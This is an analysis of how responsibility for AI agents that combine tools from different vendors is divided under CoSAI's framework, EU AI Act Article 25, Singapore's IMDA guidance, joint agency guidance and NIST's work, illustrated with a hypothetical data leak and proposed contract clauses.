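Suppose a company moves its payroll system to the cloud. If it rents bare machines, the provider secures the building and the hardware, while the customer must patch the operating system and protect the database. If it rents a managed platform, the provider also maintains the operating system. If it subscribes to a payroll application, the provider runs nearly everything, and the customer mainly decides who may log in and what data to enter.

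The model works fairly well because these parts form a stack. The application runs on the operating system, which runs on the machine. Each boundary separates two companies that have a contract with each other, and investigators can usually tell on which side a failure began.

Two tools connected to the same agent don't form a stack, because neither runs on the other. The file reader and the web client come from different makers and are connected only through the customer's agent. A cloud-style table can therefore list an owner for each tool and for the machines underneath, but have no row for the path between the two tools.

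### CoSAI's version for AI systems

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group under the standards body OASIS. In *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), it says that after an AI failure, the model's maker, the cloud company and the application team usually each blame someone else.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) is meant to prevent this. It divides an AI system into five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and calls for exactly one accountable party per component. In its tables, the "accountable" party answers for the result and the "responsible" party does the work, following a common management convention.

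In CoSAI's main example, a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data from a database. The model's maker is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to the injection and for documenting that vulnerability. The platform provider is accountable for keeping its customers' systems apart, and the application developer for the chatbot's guardrails and its access to data. The deployer is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents. This division is useful because people can ask which layer's controls failed instead of looking for a single culprit. But the chatbot's only tool is one database, so the example fits a layered division of responsibility.

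The rows relevant to combined tools are "AI plugins and data connections" and "integration security". For both, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable and the deployer responsible for doing the work. CoSAI doesn't specify whether integration security includes what two tools can do together. If it does, the application developer is accountable for combinations.

But it can be hard to tell who the application developer is. Suppose a company buys a finished agent, and one of its administrators switches on two connectors from a menu. The vendor built the application, but the administrator combined the connectors. CoSAI's table for finished applications assigns plugins to the vendor and configuration to the customer. In its table for platforms on which customers build their own agents, the customer selects the tools and the vendor supplies the catalog. An agent with a menu of connectors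 partly fits both descriptions, so the vendor and the customer could each cite the table that favors them.

CoSAI also departs from its own rule of one accountable party. At the top two of its six levels of agent autonomy, the agent's vendor and the application developer share accountability. The list of roles gives the agent platform primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, but the table for the application layer gives the agent vendor only a supporting role in safety systems. These passages can perhaps be reconciled, but in a dispute each company could cite the one that favors it.

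None of the eight roles is for a tool vendor. The list of evidence to request includes entries for makers of models, platforms, agents and AI applications, but none for a company that only supplies a tool. The Frontier Model Forum likewise divides the work among model developers, deployers and users.

CoSAI deliberately sets no consequences for failure. It leaves liability and remedies to regulation and contracts, and advises companies to cover both in their vendor agreements. A CoSAI group is still working on the framework, and a second proposal, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), came out less than a month after CoSAI's. A contract that only mentions "shared responsibility" therefore settles very little. The parties should attach the responsibility table they mean, with company names in it.

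### The EU's rule on suppliers

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals directly with companies that supply tools. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops such a system and markets it or puts it to use under its own name.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which gives the text as of April 2026, the provider and each outside supplier of tools, services or components must have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

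If a provider builds a hiring agent with a document store from one company and a messaging tool from another, it needs an agreement with each supplier, but the suppliers don't need one with each other. The provider still has to make the whole system comply, so the Act comes fairly close to making someone responsible for the combination. But the required agreements cover compliance and don't have to specify who pays if the two tools leak an applicant's file.

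A customer might also add a tool after buying the system. Article 25 treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its new provider. Whether switching on one more connector counts as a substantial modification depends on what the original provider planned for and whether the change affects compliance.

Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source license don't need an agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page says the law should encourage these developers to document their work but not make them meet the duties of other suppliers. This is reasonable, since a volunteer can't sign a contract with every company that downloads their code. The exception matters a lot for agents because many MCP servers are open source. The maker of a hiring agent that uses a free database server has no right to the developer's help, though it can read the code.

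These requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The sections containing Article 25 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A provider that signs a three-year contract with a tool supplier in December 2026 should probably include the required terms, because the contract will still be running on both dates.

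### Voluntary guidance from governments

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its agentic AI framework for organizations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026).

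IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, includes "tooling providers" among the parties involved, with MCP as an example, but assigns them no specific duties. It tells the deployer to set out the division of obligations in its contracts, ask for disclosures about data handling, and look for features such as logs of tool calls. If a vendor doesn't provide these, the deployer should consider another product, build its own or keep sensitive data away from the agent.

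IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which here means mapping every route untrusted data could take through the system. This is a sensible way to examine tools in combination, but a deployer can map only the routes it knows about. IMDA acknowledges that testing becomes harder when agents cross into systems the deployer can't inspect.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance in May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on May 1. The guidance gives developers, vendors and operators general advice and doesn't bind anyone.

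The agencies write that risks often come from interactions between components, and that analyzing each component is insufficient. They recommend two methods developed for safety engineering. System Theoretic Process Analysis looks for unsafe interactions in a whole system, and CAST is a companion method for investigating incidents.

The agencies are less specific about who should do this. They tell organizations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies, and to assign responsibility for harm the system causes. A company's policy can assign responsibility to its own staff, but it can't bind a vendor. The agencies also recommend including only components that the system's owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. Taken literally, this would rule out most remote tools, because customers can't see their code.

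The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, works on open protocols, and researches matters such as how agents prove their identity. It is meant to produce voluntary guidelines, but so far it hasn't assigned anyone responsibility for a combination of tools from different vendors.

NIST's request for comments on agent security drew more than 80 substantive replies (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*). BSA, a software industry association, replied that agents' switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, Cybersecurity Dive reported. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new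 threats and that familiar security practices need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. These comments are opinions, so they create no duties, but they suggest that American companies shouldn't expect this process to produce a binding division of responsibility soon.

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | Who is responsible for a combination |
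|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | The provider, for the whole system's compliance |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organizations that deploy agents | The deployer, for whatever the agent does |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | No | Developers, vendors and operators | Whomever each organization names |
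| NIST's initiative | No | Bodies and companies that develop standards | Nobody so far |
| NIST's summary of comments | No | Readers interested in agent security | Nobody, since it reports opinions |
| CoSAI's framework | No | All parties to an AI system | The application developer, on one reading |

### A leak that involves four companies

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent on one vendor's platform and connects it to a second vendor's document store and a third vendor's grammar service. An employee asks the agent to polish a supply contract. The agent reads the contract from the document store and sends the text to the grammar service, which keeps it to improve its product, as its terms allow. Three weeks later, a customer of the manufacturer finds its own confidential prices in an example on the grammar service's website.

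No product malfunctioned. The table shows who would have to act under the documents described above, and where they leave a gap.

| Task | Who has to do it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | The manufacturer, under its contracts and perhaps data protection law | No vendor clearly has an incident to report |
| Investigate | The manufacturer, as the accountable deployer | Nobody can make the grammar vendor open its records |
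| Fix | The manufacturer, for its own settings | Nobody has to fix the path between the tools |
| Pay | The manufacturer, at least at first | No document says what the vendors owe |

If the contract includes personal details, data protection law may require the manufacturer to tell a regulator. In the EU, this duty falls on the company that decides why and how the data is used. CoSAI expects platform providers to notify customers of incidents, but from the platform vendor's point of view there was no incident. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. A vendor whose contract requires notice of "unauthorized access" has nothing to report here, because the agent had permission for both calls.

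To investigate, the manufacturer needs records from all three vendors. Under Singapore's framework, it should have asked for logs when it chose the vendors. If it didn't, none of the documents gives it a right to those logs now. CAST, the method the agencies recommend, would require evidence from all four companies, and nobody has the authority to collect it.

The vendors would probably also cite another part of the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, which advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A manufacturer that let an agent read confidential contracts didn't follow that advice. That alone doesn't make the manufacturer liable, but it weakens its argument that somebody else should have prevented the leak.

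The manufacturer can disconnect the grammar service the same day, but only the grammar vendor can delete the text. A lasting fix might require changes by two companies. The document vendor would label each file's sensitivity, and the platform vendor would read the label and keep confidential text away from outside tools. Neither change would help much without the other, and no document specifies who should go first. The platform vendor might also refuse on the grounds that the customer chose the tools, as Anthropic did in the dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions.

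The manufacturer's customer will probably claim its losses from the manufacturer, with which it has a contract. CoSAI cites a case in which a Canadian airline had to pay a passenger $812.02 because its chatbot had misstated the airline's policy. The sum was small and the case didn't involve combined tools, but it shows that a company can't easily avoid responsibility for what its AI system tells a customer.

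The manufacturer's contracts with the vendors determine whether it gets any of the money back. Software contracts often cap a vendor's liability at one year's fees. Suppose all three contracts have such a cap, the customer's loss is $400,000, and the manufacturer pays $60,000 a year for the platform, $20,000 for the document store and $1,200 for the grammar service. Even if the manufacturer could prove that all three vendors were at fault, it would recover at most $81,200, about a fifth of the loss. The grammar vendor, which published the prices, would owe at most $1,200, because the cap depends on the tool's annual fee, however much harm an agent does with it.

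If the agent screened job applicants in the EU and the leak happened in 2028, the provider would need written agreements with both tool vendors, which might give it a right to some of the records. If the grammar tool were free, open-source software, its developer would be exempt. The gap in the "Pay" row would remain either way.

### Clauses a deployer could ask for

A contract could close several of these gaps. The clauses below combine advice from IMDA and CoSAI with terms suggested by the manufacturer's case.

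| Clause | Possible wording | Effect in the manufacturer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data use | The vendor deletes submitted text within a day and doesn't reuse it | Prevents this leak, if the grammar vendor complies |
| Notice of tool changes | 30 days' notice before a tool gains a new action or sends data to a new recipient | Helps only if the grammar service began keeping text after the manufacturer connected it |
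| Notice of incidents | The vendor reports any disclosure the customer didn't approve, even if the access was authorized | Makes the published prices a reportable incident |
| Access to logs | The vendor supplies its records of tool calls within three working days and keeps them for a year | Shows when the text arrived and where it went |
| Help with investigations | The vendor answers questions and may share evidence with the customer's other named vendors | Lets the three vendors compare records |
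| A separate liability cap | A higher limit for losses from leaked data | Could raise the recoverable amount well above $81,200 |

Only the clause on investigations deals with the relationship between vendors. Without it, the platform vendor might refuse to show the grammar vendor its logs because the logs are confidential. The log clause could also help if it required each vendor to record a session number supplied by the customer. Investigators could then match the two calls without guessing from the timestamps.

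A clause requiring 30 days' notice of changes needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which a vendor shouldn't delay. A clause also only works if the vendor honors it, so it would not have stopped the developer of postmark-mcp, who added the malicious line on purpose.

Getting vendors to accept these clauses is harder than writing them, especially the grammar vendor, whose contract matters most in this case but pays it only $1,200 a year. If the vendor won't agree to delete the text, the manufacturer should follow IMDA's advice and keep confidential documents away from that tool.

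Small companies would benefit from standard terms that vendors already accept. Article 25 allows the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Companies could also use these terms for other agents, though vendors would be free to refuse them.

A directory listing is a poor substitute for a contract. The customer still has to judge the risks of a tool that has Anthropic's Verified label. Removing a dangerous connector from the directory doesn't give the manufacturer any logs or compensation.

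Companies could also copy the construction industry, where a client often hires one main contractor that answers for the electricians and plumbers. The platform vendor could sell the agent with a set of tools it has tested, accept liability for how they work together and make its own contracts with the toolmakers. CoSAI recommends a step in this direction, advising customers with fully autonomous agents to get contractual commitments from the agent vendor about decisions that span several fields. The customer would pay more and have fewer tools to choose from. The vendor presumably wouldn't accept liability for tools the customer adds itself, but the customer would know exactly when it becomes responsible for the combination.

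Before a leak happens, a deployer should test whether its vendor contracts work. CoSAI's implementation plan allows a month for updating these contracts, which seems optimistic for a company with a dozen vendors. The plan later schedules tests of coordination with vendors and exercises in which staff talk through an invented incident. The manufacturer could use the leaked contract as its scenario and time how long each vendor takes to hand over its records.
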